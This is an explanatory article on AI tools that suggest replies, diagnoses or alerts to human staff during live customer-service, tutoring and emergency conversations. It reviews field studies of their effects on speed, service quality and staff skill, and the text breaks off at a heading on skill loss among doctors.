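# Responsibility and monitoring when an AI advises a person during a live conversation

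## How an AI advises a person during a live conversation

In live AI assistance, an AI system follows a conversation between two people and advises one of them while they are still talking. Contact centres, tutoring companies and at least one emergency service have tried it. Vendors often sell it as "agent assist", because contact centres call their staff agents. The person who sees the advice while talking or typing is the *speaker*. The customer, caller, patient or student at the other end is the *listener*, who receives only what the speaker says or types. The AI is the *assistant*, and anything it shows the speaker during the conversation is a *suggestion*.

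### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells a shop's chat service that a kettle delivered nineteen days ago has a crack in its base, and asks for a refund. A few seconds later, the AI's draft reply appears on the speaker's screen. It contains an apology, confirmation that the order qualifies for a full refund, and a question about whether to pay it to the original card. The speaker shortens the apology and sends the reply with the rest unchanged, and the customer agrees to have the refund paid to that card.

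The assistant starts with the text of what the customer says. Chat messages are already text, but software has to transcribe telephone calls. *Enterprise Sales Copilot* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration system from Salesforce, a business-software company, that streams call audio to a speech-recognition service. The service returns provisional text while the person talks and then a final version, and the system passes only the final version to the next step. The system keeps the last 60 seconds of conversation, and a language model checks them for a question about a product. When the model detects one, it passes on the question, a category such as pricing or claims, and a confidence score.

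Next the system needs to know what this customer bought and when, and what the shop allows. Service staff on Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, have long had both in a sidebar. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel with the customer's order history and earlier contacts, beside a library of standard replies and procedures that staff search by keyword. An AI assistant can take over that search. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches relevant passages or records and places them in the language model's input, so that the model has the shop's actual rules when it writes.

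People rarely phrase a request the way a company files its documents, so many systems rewrite it before searching. *Redefining CX with Agentic AI* (Agrawal, De Maria and colleagues, 2025), the vendor Minerva CQ's account of its own product for live calls, gives the example of a caller who wants "to get a travel plan". The software turns this into a question that the document store can answer, such as which travel offers are available. Earlier parts of the conversation matter too. At the software company studied in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a customer who cannot track employees' hours on business trips may have a technical fault or may own the version without that feature. The right reply depends on which version the customer mentioned earlier.

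A mistake at this stage is hard to see later. Suppose the shop gives customers 14 days to return something they no longer want and 30 days to return something faulty. If the search brings back the 14-day rule for the cracked kettle, the model can write a courteous, fluent refusal that sounds no different from a correct one. Some interfaces help a little. The cards in the Salesforce demonstration show the question detected, a two-to-four-sentence answer, the source of the data and the confidence score.

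The speaker then decides what to do with the suggestion. On Taobao, staff can send it with one click, copy it into the chat box and edit it, or ignore it and write their own reply. The assistant bases its next suggestion on the conversation, including the customer's answer. The platform logs the sender, time, type and content of each message, along with the length of the chat, any rating the customer gives and any later contact.

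Advice must arrive quickly to be useful in a live conversation. Qiu and colleagues measured an average of 2.8 seconds on twenty test questions: 0.7 to detect the question, 0.8 to find the facts and 1.3 to write the answer. These times exclude transcription, so a real caller would wait longer. The system detected all twenty questions, but they were all about products, so the test doesn't show how often a card would appear when nobody had asked anything. In Minerva CQ's live calls, searching documents typically took five to nine seconds, while stored answers to common questions came back in under half a second. Nine seconds is a long silence on the telephone, so a speaker who wants to avoid it has to start answering before the advice arrives.

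### Four forms of advice

The most familiar form of advice is a drafted reply, as in the example of the cracked kettle. The assistant writes words for the listener, but they have no effect until the speaker sends them or says them aloud. The tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied offers such drafts along with links to technical documents, and shows nothing when it has too little training data for the situation. Some tools show advice only on request. With Tutor CoPilot, which Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested in online mathematics lessons (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2024), the tutor has to press a button first. The tutor then sees three possible replies and can edit them, generate new ones or pick a different teaching strategy.

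An assistant may instead propose a diagnosis or a next step. Taobao's tool produces two lines. The first names the problem, such as a customer asking about the status of an exchange, and the second proposes an action, such as speeding up the exchange. Staff can send these lines as messages, so this form overlaps with the drafted reply. But a diagnosis can change the outcome even if none of it is sent to the customer, as long as the speaker believes it and acts on it. For example, a speaker who accepts the diagnosis "change of mind, outside the return period" will refuse the kettle refund in their own words.

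An AI can warn a speaker without giving them anything to say to the other person. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested such a warning on emergency calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. For every second of a call, a model estimated the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. Once the estimate passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore the alert, but the trial's protocol required anyone who heeded it to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once. The alert could therefore make a difference only if the dispatcher noticed it while questioning the caller, trusted it over their own impression so far and acted differently as a result.

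The remaining form is approval before sending. The AI drafts every message, and a human must approve, edit or replace each one before it goes out. Tutors worked this way in a British school trial run by the LearnLM Team at Google and the tutoring platform Eedi (2025), reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. As with drafted replies, nothing goes out without a human action, but a supervising tutor has to review every draft and sees the AI's answer before writing one. A Taobao employee, by contrast, can work all day without looking at the suggestion box, and 17.9% of the staff who had the tool during the company's experiment never used a suggestion.

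### Typed and spoken conversation

In chat, a speaker usually clicks a suggestion to use it, and software can store that click. Google Cloud's *Send feedback to Agent Assist*, the documentation for one widely sold type of tool, lists the events a company can record: whether a suggestion appeared on the screen, whether the speaker clicked or copied it, and whether the speaker rated it as correct. The company's own software has to send these events back, so the log omits any event it doesn't send.

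A click is also an imprecise measure of whether a speaker followed a suggestion. A speaker may click on a suggestion, read it and delete it. Wang and colleagues counted more than 2,000 uses of Tutor CoPilot, but their data do not separate a tutor's first press of the button from a later click on another strategy. A speaker who reads a draft and then types the same thing leaves no click. To include such cases, the vendor in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a suggestion as followed if the speaker either copied it or typed something very similar.

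On a call, the speaker glances at the card while the customer is talking, takes in part of it and paraphrases it aloud a second or two later, without clicking anything. If the company records its calls, it has the speaker's words but no record of where they came from. For example, if the card shows that refunds take five working days and the speaker tells the caller "about a week", the speaker may have read the card or may have already known the answer. The company could compare the transcript with what was on the screen at the time, much as the chat vendor compared typed text. However, that would only show resemblance, which is weaker evidence than a click that the speaker used the card, and a good paraphrase would score badly.

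Warnings are easier to trace on a call because acting on one leaves a record, such as an ambulance dispatch. Even so, Blomberg and colleagues needed trained evaluators to review recorded calls to determine when each dispatcher had recognised the cardiac arrest.

In spoken conversations, transcription can introduce errors. If a program transcribes "fifteen days" as "fifty days", every later stage will use the wrong number, and the person being advised, who heard the caller correctly, may not notice that the advice answers a different question. Chat needs no transcription, but Taobao's staff were handling an average of 2.7 chats at once, so the person deciding whether to send a draft was often in the middle of another conversation.

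### Related arrangements and current use

An assistant that advises a human differs from a chatbot that talks to the customer directly, because the human can stop the assistant's words from reaching the customer. A customer may deal with both within minutes. On Taobao, a chatbot answers first. If it fails to settle the matter, the customer can move to a human in the same chat window, and the assistant begins advising that human only then.

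The other extreme is a person who merely repeats what an AI produces and has no choice about it. Speakers can choose what to say, but some may rarely use that choice. In Alibaba's experiment, 6.2% of the staff with access used the tool in every chat they handled. A chat counted if they used even one suggestion, so the figure doesn't show that they repeated everything the tool produced.

Newer products can also act partly as chatbots. *Quiq launches Voice Assist for live customer calls* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a tool that advises the speaker and can send the customer a tracking link or a gift voucher during the call. If the speaker does not have to confirm such a message, the tool is acting as a chatbot within a human's call. The tool launched in September 2026, but it is unclear who uses it, because the well-known brands that the vendor names are customers of the company and may not use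 this tool.

Better evidence of use comes from organisations that run these tools. Bank of America (2026) stated in July that more than 18,000 of its employees use EricaAssist, its in-house assistant, and that new generative features deliver guidance in under three seconds. The speed is the bank's own figure. *BofA enhances AI-powered tool to resolve client needs faster* (Reuters, 2026) described the users as customer service representatives who receive the guidance during conversations. Alibaba opened its tool to all of Taobao's official service staff in February 2024, the day after its experiment ended. The Copenhagen calls are too old to show what emergency lines use now.

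### Terms for reliance and error

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice while giving too little weight to evidence against it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, use a standard definition in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the refund chat, a speaker who normally checks the order date and the returns policy would show this bias by sending a finished draft from the screen without opening either. Often the draft is right and no harm follows, but skipping the check is still automation bias.

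A *commission error* is a mistake made by following wrong advice. The speaker who sends the refusal written from the 14-day rule makes this error. So did the medical students who withheld a safe medicine because of a false alert in Lyell and colleagues' experiment with a simulated prescribing system.

An *omission error* is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, the customer might also mention a slight electric shock from the kettle. The shop's rules require a safety report, but the assistant shows nothing about it, and the speaker never files one. Omission errors are hard to identify from a single case, because the speaker might have missed the remark even without an assistant, so researchers compare people who have the tool with people who do not. A dispatcher who dismisses a correct alert makes a different mistake, because the system did give a prompt.

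The *acceptance rate* is the share of suggestions, or of conversations with suggestions, in which the speaker uses the AI's words with or without edits. Companies count this differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report an average of 38% of suggestions, including those that staff retyped in similar words. Ni and colleagues report that staff used at least one suggestion in 21.5% of chats, not counting retyped suggestions. The two rates therefore don't show which workforce relied on its assistant more.

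The *catch rate* is the share of wrong suggestions that the speaker rejects or corrects before they reach the listener. A speaker who fixes the date in a draft and sends the rest has both accepted the suggestion and caught the error. Click data alone is not enough to calculate the catch rate, because someone must first establish which suggestions were wrong. The acceptance rate is not a substitute either. Suppose two speakers each see 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong, and each sends 900 unaltered and rejects 100. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%. If one speaker's rejections include 40 of the wrong suggestions, that speaker's catch rate is 80%. If the other speaker rejects only good suggestions, that speaker's catch rate is zero.

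## Effects on speed, service quality and customers

Acceptance and catch rates measure what speakers do with suggestions, but not whether the conversation goes better for the listener. Testing that requires comparing similar conversations with and without an assistant. Four field studies have made this comparison with working staff and real customers or students. In all four, newer or lower-rated staff gained the most. The results on quality varied more. In the largest randomised study, customers became happier, but their problems came back as often as before.

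### How the studies made their comparisons

At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. The company rolled out its assistant mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Licences were limited, and nobody could start before attending a three-hour online training session. Managers decided who attended when, so the order was not random. The people who got the assistant were also better at the job before it arrived, solving 2.0 problems an hour compared with 1.7 for colleagues who never received it.

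A straight comparison of the two groups would therefore overstate the tool's benefit. The researchers instead measured how each person's results changed after they got access, and subtracted the change over the same months among people without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of lasting differences between people. It can't rule out that managers picked people who were about to improve anyway. A pilot in August 2020 partly addresses this concern, because the company chose at random which of about 50 people would receive the assistant. The researchers could identify only the 22 who received it, so they compared them with all colleagues who did not yet have it, and found gains similar to those in the main rollout.

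Zhang and Narayandas, in *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, describe how an unnamed company gave its chat staff suggested replies in batches, starting on 18 January 2021. The experiment covered 138 staff and more than 250,000 conversations over a year, according to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary of the results from the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Staff learned only the day before that they would get the tool, and their earlier speed, workload and length of service did not predict when they got it. Everyone had the tool by the end, so each batch could serve as a comparison group only until it received the tool.

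Alibaba ran a simpler experiment on Taobao, with 5,940 service staff who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, the company gave the assistant to 2,895 of them, chosen at random, while the other 3,045 worked as before. Including records from the four weeks before the experiment, Ni and colleagues had data on 2.56 million chats. Customers rated only about 15% of these. Access to the assistant did not change how often they gave a rating, so the two groups' scores can be compared fairly, although customers who rate chats may differ from those who don't.

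In the Tutor CoPilot trial, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned tutors to work with or without the tool. Their analysis covers 783 tutors, 388 of them with the tool, and 1,013 students aged roughly eight to twelve in a school district in the southern United States, over 4,136 sessions between March and May 2024. Students got whichever tutor was free, so a child might have a tutor with the tool one day and one without it the next. This allowed the researchers to measure effects within a session, but made effects on a whole year's learning very hard to detect. They had registered end-of-year mathematics scores as their outcome, but switched to session results when students' exposure to the tool was less consistent than planned. These were chiefly results on the "exit ticket", an end-of-lesson check that students must pass before moving on to the next lesson.

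The newest of these data are from May 2024, and the oldest assistant used an early GPT model. The models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable, so the effect sizes below shouldn't serve as forecasts. The patterns in who gained and which measures changed are more likely to last.

### Faster replies and more problems solved per hour

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that access to the assistant at the software company raised the number of problems solved per hour by 0.30, or 15.2%, from an average of 1.97. Nearly all of the gain came from getting through more conversations. The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, from about 43 minutes, and staff handled about 15% more chats per hour, partly because they could manage more of them at once. The share of chats that ended with the problem solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

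The size of the estimated gain depends on the statistical method. Without adjustments for individual staff and their length of service, the estimate was 23.9%. When the researchers used a whole team's start date, to get around managers' choices about individuals, the gain was 0.55 problems an hour, nearly double the main figure. The direction of the effect is secure, but the often-repeated 15% is less exact than it seems.

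Staff in Zhang and Narayandas's experiment replied to customers' messages about 22% faster once they had the tool. At Taobao, access to the AI tool cut the time staff took to identify the customer's problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. This saved only about three of the roughly 35 seconds that identifying the problem took on average, and about five seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes.

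The small effect on total length makes sense because Taobao's assistant gives its advice near the start. The rest of the chat may involve contacting the seller or waiting for approval in another system, and a quick diagnosis doesn't shorten either. A support chat about business software is mostly diagnosis, so an assistant can speed up much more of it.

Taobao's staff had a similar impression of who the tool helped most. In an anonymous survey five months after the experiment, 77.5% of respondents in the two lowest performance ranks agreed that it made them faster and 66.5% agreed that it improved their service quality, compared with 67.7% and 61.3% in the top rank.

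### Having the assistant and using it

Many people who have an AI assistant ignore it most of the time, so there are two effects to measure. The *effect of access* is the average difference between people who have the assistant and people who don't, whether or not they use it. It shows what happened when a company switched the assistant on. The *effect of use* is an estimate of what the suggestions do when staff send them.

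Comparing chats in which staff used a suggestion with chats in which they didn't would not measure the effect of using one, because staff choose when to do so. At Taobao, staff with lower earlier ratings used the assistant more. Their chats would tend to get lower ratings anyway, so the comparison would make the assistant's effect on ratings look worse than it is.

Ni and colleagues avoid this by relying on the random assignment. If access affects ratings only through use, then

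effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use caused by access.

Access to the AI raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. On days with ratings, it also raised the share of chats in which staff used a suggestion by 22.8 percentage points. Dividing 0.042 by 0.228 gives 0.184 points, the estimated gain from using a suggestion in every chat rather than none. The same method turns the 7.9% saving in identification time into 27.6%, and the 1.1% saving in chat length into 4.1%. For repeat contacts within three days, the effect of access and the estimated effect of using a suggestion in every chat are both zero.

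The formula assumes that the tool affects outcomes only when the log records its use, but a diagnosis can also influence a speaker who never sends it. To check for this, the researchers looked at people who had the tool and never used a suggestion. They identified problems no faster than people without the tool, which supports the estimate for speed. Their ratings were 0.039 points higher, which the researchers treat as reassuring because it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But it is also almost exactly the size of the average gain from access, 0.042. People who never use a tool are an unusual group, so this doesn't prove that something other than use raised the ratings. Still, the 0.184 estimate for ratings deserves much less confidence than the 27.6% estimate for speed.

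Tutor CoPilot shows the same gap between the effect of having access and the effect of using the tool. Students were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the exit ticket when their tutor had access (66% against 62%), and an estimated 14 points more likely when the tutor used it. The ratio of the two effects implies that access led tutors to use the tool in about three out of ten sessions.

At the software company, Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped staff by how many suggestions they followed in their first month. Productivity rose by about 10% among those who followed the fewest and by close to 25% among those who followed the most. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of following suggestions, since those who followed them may have been the people who stood to gain most.

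### Results by earlier performance

At the software company, staff in the lowest fifth for skill solved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant, while those in the top fifth solved no more than before. The skill score combined speed, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction over three months. Separately from skill, experience also affected the gain. People in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while people with more than a year in the job showed no gain. New staff who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, which took colleagues without it eight to ten months. The software's outages give some evidence on whether these new staff had learned more or just had good advice on the screen.

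One likely reason is the training data. The vendor had marked top performers' conversations for the model to learn from, and the assistant then suggested their habits to everyone. This gave novices something new, but experts already worked that way. With the assistant, the best staff solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted them, or that they may have accepted its drafts because it was easier, even when they would have written something better.

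The two smaller trials had similar results. In Zhang and Narayandas's study, both newer and longer-serving staff replied faster, but customers' mood showed a clear improvement only with staff who had been in the job for less than about six months. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary gives a much larger figure, a 70% cut in response time, but this is the statistical model's projection for a "hypothetical brand new agent".

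With Tutor CoPilot, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65% among students of lower-rated tutors and from 61% to 68% among students of less experienced tutors. The higher the tutor's rating, the smaller the gain. Students whose lower-rated tutors had the tool did at least as well as students of higher-rated tutors without it.

Taobao's results are more extreme. Ni and colleagues ranked staff by average customer rating in the four weeks before the experiment and split them into fifths. The table shows the effect of access in each fifth.

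| Fifth, by earlier rating | Chats in which staff used a suggestion | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating | Repeat contacts within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39.3% | −6.4% | +0.812 | no change |
| Second | 25.3% | −10.4% | +0.185 | no clear change |
| Middle | 21.9% | −10.9% | +0.076 | no clear change |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −7.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Top | 18.3% | −3.9% | −0.283 | +0.9 points |

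A rise of 0.812 on a five-point scale is very large for a text box that staff used in two chats out of five. The fall among the top-rated staff is also large. It occurred among people who had been in the job for about four months on average, so the top group were the best-rated beginners, and their results are weak evidence about veterans. They still received better ratings than the lowest fifth during the experiment, 3.85 against 2.98.

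There is good reason to doubt the size of these numbers, because each person who later got the tool had received only about 38 ratings on average in the four weeks that determined the ranking. Individual ratings vary so widely that the average of 38 ratings will be off by roughly 0.3 points by chance. Some people were in the lowest fifth because of a bad month and would have recovered without the tool, while some in the top fifth had a lucky month. This effect, called regression to the mean, would produce gains at the bottom and losses at the top even if the tool did nothing.

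Comparing people who had the tool with people in the same fifth who didn't would remove the problem, since chance highs and lows would fade equally in both groups. Ni and colleagues describe their estimates in this way. However, the daily adjustments they list appear to be common to all staff rather than separate for each fifth, and in that case the estimates still include the drift back towards the average. The raw averages also suggest this. In the lowest fifth, ratings among staff with the tool rose by 0.797 points, which is almost the whole of the estimated effect. If the tool's effect was that large, hardly any of the rise came from the recovery that one would expect anyway. The matching averages for staff without the tool would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't report them.

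Weaker staff at Taobao probably gained more than stronger staff, though 0.812 and −0.283 probably both overstate the effect. The researchers report that the pattern also appears when they group staff by other measures, such as speed, where luck in ratings should matter less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who did check for regression to the mean, found that problems solved per hour rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds, whereas regression to the mean would have lowered the rate in the top third. Their check doesn't cover the small losses in quality among the best staff.

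### Switching between chats

Ni and colleagues propose that the assistant disrupted the way the best-rated staff divided their attention, which would explain the losses among those staff if those losses are at least partly real. They counted a switch whenever someone with several chats open sent consecutive messages in different chats, and measured how long the first customer waited for that person to return.

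Using the assistant increased this time away by an estimated 26.9% among the top fifth, the only group in which it rose, although the statistical evidence for the increase is weak. Their replies became 9.0% slower over the whole chat and 19.0% slower in the closing stage, when staff confirm that the problem is settled. The share of customers who returned within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, while later returns barely changed. Customers who return that soon probably haven't had time to discover that a solution failed, so it is more likely that the chat ended before they had finished. In chats from before the experiment, longer time away was also associated with lower ratings and more repeat contacts.

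The researchers tested four other explanations:

- **Harder cases or worse advice.** The mix of problems was similar in every fifth, with refunds making up about 77%. The category in the assistant's suggestion also agreed with the one that staff finally recorded about as often for the top fifth as for the lowest. These are broad categories, however, and two refund cases can differ greatly in difficulty.
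- **Too much trust in poor suggestions.** The top fifth used suggestions less than half as often as the lowest fifth, and were about as selective as everyone else.
- **Time spent deciding.** They took 6.4 seconds on average to decide about a suggestion, against 7.7 in the lowest fifth. Their replies did not slow down in the opening stage, where the suggestions appear.
- **A heavier workload.** They handled no more chats, in total or at once, than top-fifth staff without the assistant.

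It is unclear why a drafted diagnosis would make good staff switch between chats more. The draft may have made opening another chat so easy that they did so before finishing with the current customer. About half of their switches were to a chat in its opening stage, but the proportion was much the same among the middle and fourth fifths of staff, whose ratings did not fall. Regression to the mean could also play a part. Staff who happened to switch little in the weeks used for ranking would have earned better ratings, and an ordinary return to busier weeks would then look like disruption. The researchers say the evidence is consistent with their account but do not call it proof.

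### Customers write less

The assistant also changed what customers did, though they never saw it. Ni and colleagues estimate that using suggestions in every chat at Taobao would reduce both the number of pictures customers sent and the length of their messages by about a tenth. Customers also sent more brief replies such as "yes", "okay" or "received". Staff answered faster and sent more messages per customer message, but did not spend less time typing.

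This may simply have saved customers some effort, since they have less to explain if the speaker opens by naming the order and the likely problem. But a customer's explanation is also evidence. A customer with the cracked kettle might normally send a photograph showing that it is faulty. If the speaker's first message says that the customer would like to return an unwanted item, a hurried customer may answer "yes", meaning only that they want to return it. The speaker then sees nothing to contradict the wrong diagnosis. The unchanged rate of repeat contacts suggests that such misunderstandings did not become much more common overall, but it can't show how often they happened.

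In Zhang and Narayandas's customer-service experiment, staff with the assistant also sent more messages, but the researchers suggest this was because quicker replies encouraged customers to write back more. They scored the staff's messages with a language model and found more empathy, information and solutions, with the largest increase in empathy. Customers of the software company became more polite to staff and asked for a supervisor less often. Very fast replies could also backfire, because some customers who had just dealt with a chatbot took the speed as a sign that they were still talking to one.

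### Satisfaction and solved problems

The four studies used different methods to ask for or infer listeners' opinions. Three also had some measure of whether the conversation achieved its purpose.

| Study | Listeners' opinion or mood | Whether the conversation achieved its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Satisfaction unchanged | Share of problems solved up 1.3 points, not statistically significant |
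| Zhang and Narayandas | Mood at the end of the chat improved | Not among the main outcomes |
| Ni and colleagues | Rating up 0.042 points | Repeat contacts unchanged |
| Wang and colleagues | Ratings of session and tutor unchanged | Exit tickets passed up 4 points |

At Taobao, 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days. The estimated effect of access to the assistant on this rate rules out a change of more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, which is good evidence that the assistant had almost no effect on average. Over the same four weeks, the share of raters who gave a score of one or two out of five fell by 1.2 percentage points.

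Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to what staff had the power to do. The assistant helped them understand the problem and word a reply, but it gave them no new remedies, and Alibaba's rules about refunds and exchanges stayed the same. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle writes a day after the 30-day limit for faulty goods. With the assistant, the speaker can recognise the problem sooner and refuse more kindly. The customer gives four points for a quick, polite answer, but writes again two days later because the kettle is still cracked.

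In Zhang and Narayandas's experiment, staff answered repeat complaints faster with the assistant, but the customers' mood barely improved. These customers had recurring problems, such as failed deliveries, that the chat staff couldn't control. Mood improved much more when customers wanted to cancel a subscription, where the assistant could help staff find out why and offer an alternative. Good wording seems to help less when the customer has already heard an apology for the same failure.

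Repeat contacts are also an imperfect measure. A customer who gives up in frustration doesn't return, so the case counts as a success. A customer who returns only to ask when a refund will arrive may count as a failure, even though the speaker handled the case correctly. These errors wouldn't explain why ratings rose, but they could hide small changes in how many problems staff solved.

The tutoring trial found the opposite gap. More students passed their exit tickets, but students rated their sessions and tutors no higher. The average session rating was already 4.77 out of 5 without the tool, so it had little room to rise. Tutors with Tutor CoPilot also asked students to explain their reasoning more often and gave less generic praise, which may help a child learn without making the lesson more pleasant. The tool cost roughly $20 per tutor per year, and a tutoring company that looked only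 at student ratings would have seen no return on that money.

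## Whether the people who are advised gain or lose skill

New staff at the software company who had the assistant improved several times faster than colleagues without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a "learning curve" because they can't tell from the productivity figures whether people were learning or just following the advice on the screen. The difference matters when the software crashes or drafts something wrong.

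### Three abilities and how to test them

A speaker may perform better while using the assistant, perform better later without it, or become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. These abilities can change separately, so each needs its own test.

Trials that compare staff with and without a tool measure performance while advised. They don't measure skill, and neither does the drop in performance when the tool disappears. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a framework for studying people who check claims with AI help, defines two quantities to keep these apart:

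tool-removal cost = performance with the tool now − performance without it now

transfer effect = later unaided performance after practice with AI − later unaided performance after some other activity

If a speaker solves three problems an hour with the assistant and two without it, removing the assistant lowers output by one problem an hour. That drop doesn't show whether the speaker has gained or lost skill, because the speaker might have solved one and a half or two and a half an hour before ever using the assistant. To find out whether skill has changed, researchers have to test people without AI, after a delay to rule out a short-lived effect, and on new cases to rule out memory of an earlier answer. The comparison also matters, because people may learn something from working with an assistant but less than they would have learned from doing the same work alone.

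To test how well people judge the advice, researchers need suggestions they know to be right or wrong. The catch rate measures how often people spot the wrong ones, and a count of the right ones they reject shows whether they are just suspicious of everything. The customer-service studies measured neither. Trattner describes a related four-week study by Rani and colleagues, in which people judged claims more accurately while an AI helped them. Their accuracy before receiving help didn't detectably improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new items just after using the AI fell over the weeks. The study had no group working without AI, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall.

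### What happened when the assistant failed

The best evidence on unaided skill in live conversations comes from occasional outages of the vendor's software, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On the morning of 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system by running a load test, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

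Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the vendor's technical reports to identify the largest outages, then estimated how much faster staff handled chats during those periods than before they had the assistant. They had no data on whether each chat solved the problem, so they analyzed only how long chats lasted.

When the assistant was working, chats became about 10–15% shorter soon after staff got access, and the reduction stayed fairly stable. During outages, staff who had used the assistant for about a month were barely faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster.

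The researchers then divided staff by how often they had followed suggestions in their first month. Those who had followed many soon became faster during outages, while those who had followed few showed no such improvement, even after months of access.

Staff seem to have learned from the assistant, because the benefit that remained when it failed grew with exposure and appeared only among people who had taken its advice. If the assistant had only supplied words to copy, that benefit should have vanished. The researchers suggest that staff learned from customers' reactions. Only staff who tried an unfamiliar habit, such as pausing to recap the problem, could find out whether it helped. Before the assistant, staff had brief weekly coaching sessions, in which managers could discuss only a few chats and often just told people to work faster.

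### How well the outage evidence holds up

An outage of an hour or two shows what people can do shortly after losing the assistant, not what they would remember months later. Some may have recalled a suggestion from that morning, since half of all chats were about payroll, taxes or account access. But recent memory should also have helped people with only one month's exposure to the assistant, and they gained almost nothing.

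Chats during outages were an estimated 15–25% shorter than before adoption, a larger reduction than when the assistant was working. Learning alone doesn't explain why people would be faster without help than with it. The estimates are noisy, and the researchers acknowledge that outages were rare and not necessarily random, so staff may have been handling different kinds of chats. Some chats during outages may also have been assisted, because people who had logged in before a crash could keep receiving suggestions. The increase in the effect with exposure is therefore more informative than its estimated size.

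The comparison between staff who followed the suggestions and staff who didn't is weaker evidence, because staff chose whether to follow them. People who tried many suggestions in their first month may have been keen learners who would have improved anyway. A company could properly test whether the assistant changes people's skill by giving it to randomly chosen staff and later switching it off.

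The tool was also new, and the data become thin about five months after adoption. During those months staff still had plenty of unaided practice, because the assistant stayed silent in at least a third of chats and they ignored most of its suggestions. Someone who had spent three years approving a draft of every message would have had far less practice. The outages are modest evidence that staff learned to work faster within a few months, but they don't show whether staff solved more problems unaided or got better at catching errors.

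### Staff began to write more alike

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined whether less skilled staff began to write like the best staff. They converted each person's messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared them using cosine similarity. A score of 0 means the texts are unrelated, and 1 means they have the same meaning.

Before the assistant arrived, a person's messages had a similarity of 0.67 from one month to the next. After people adopted it, their writing moved away from their earlier style, and less skilled staff changed more than top performers. The similarity between high- and low-skilled people's messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among staff with the assistant and stayed at 0.55 among those without it. That rise is substantial, given that even a skilled person's own messages from before and after adoption had a similarity of only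 0.67.

The researchers call this evidence "only suggestive", partly because changes in what customers ask about also change what staff write. Copying could also explain it, since the messages of two people who paste the same drafts will become more alike even if neither has learned anything. The same doubt applies to the improvement in English, which was larger among staff in the Philippines than in the United States. Messages written during outages could help separate habit from copying, but the outage analysis covered only chat length.

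### Feedback after the conversation

If an AI gives feedback only after a conversation, the speaker has to remember it and use it without help in the next one. Improvement in that next conversation is better evidence of skill than improvement while the AI is advising, although it doesn't show that live suggestions would teach as much.

Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a financial services company whose AI assessed call-centre staff to guide their training. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff still waiting for it. Calls became 10% shorter. Newer staff gained more speed because they put customers on hold less, while communication style improved more among long-serving staff. Customer satisfaction rose slightly. By contrast, the live assistant at the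 software company did little for experienced staff. One possible reason for the difference is that feedback can address a person's own habits.

A newer experiment, which Hisham Abdulhalim and four colleagues published in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing* in September 2026, had less encouraging results. *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives a news account. At an American software company, a model predicted the customer's satisfaction rating from the call transcript and details such as interruptions and speaking patterns. Some support staff received only the usual coaching. Others could also open a dashboard with daily feedback on their estimated performance, and some of this group saw their team's average as well.

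Offering the dashboard had little overall effect. Performance improved among staff who chose to look at it, though by less when it included the comparison with colleagues. As in the outage study, people who sought out the advice may have differed from those who didn't. The study also measured success by the model's own predicted rating, so staff may partly have learned what raises that score, which may not make real customers happier.

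Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested conversational skill more directly. They randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise by text with AI-simulated patients, either alone or with AI feedback on their replies. The feedback came only after the counsellor had sent a reply, and it explained what the reply had missed and offered an alternative. In a single 75-minute session, the group with feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what a patient had expressed. The group without feedback did not improve at either skill and became less empathetic, scoring 0.72 standard deviations below the other group on empathy at the end.

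Speakers can learn from a listener's reactions only about things that visibly change those reactions. The simulated patients were sceptical of advice, and both groups of counsellors learned to give less of it. But the patients responded no differently to empathetic and unempathetic replies, which may be why counsellors practising alone gave up on empathy. Similarly, a customer who is politely but wrongly refused may say thank you and leave, so the speaker would not learn of the mistake.

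### Loss of skill among doctors

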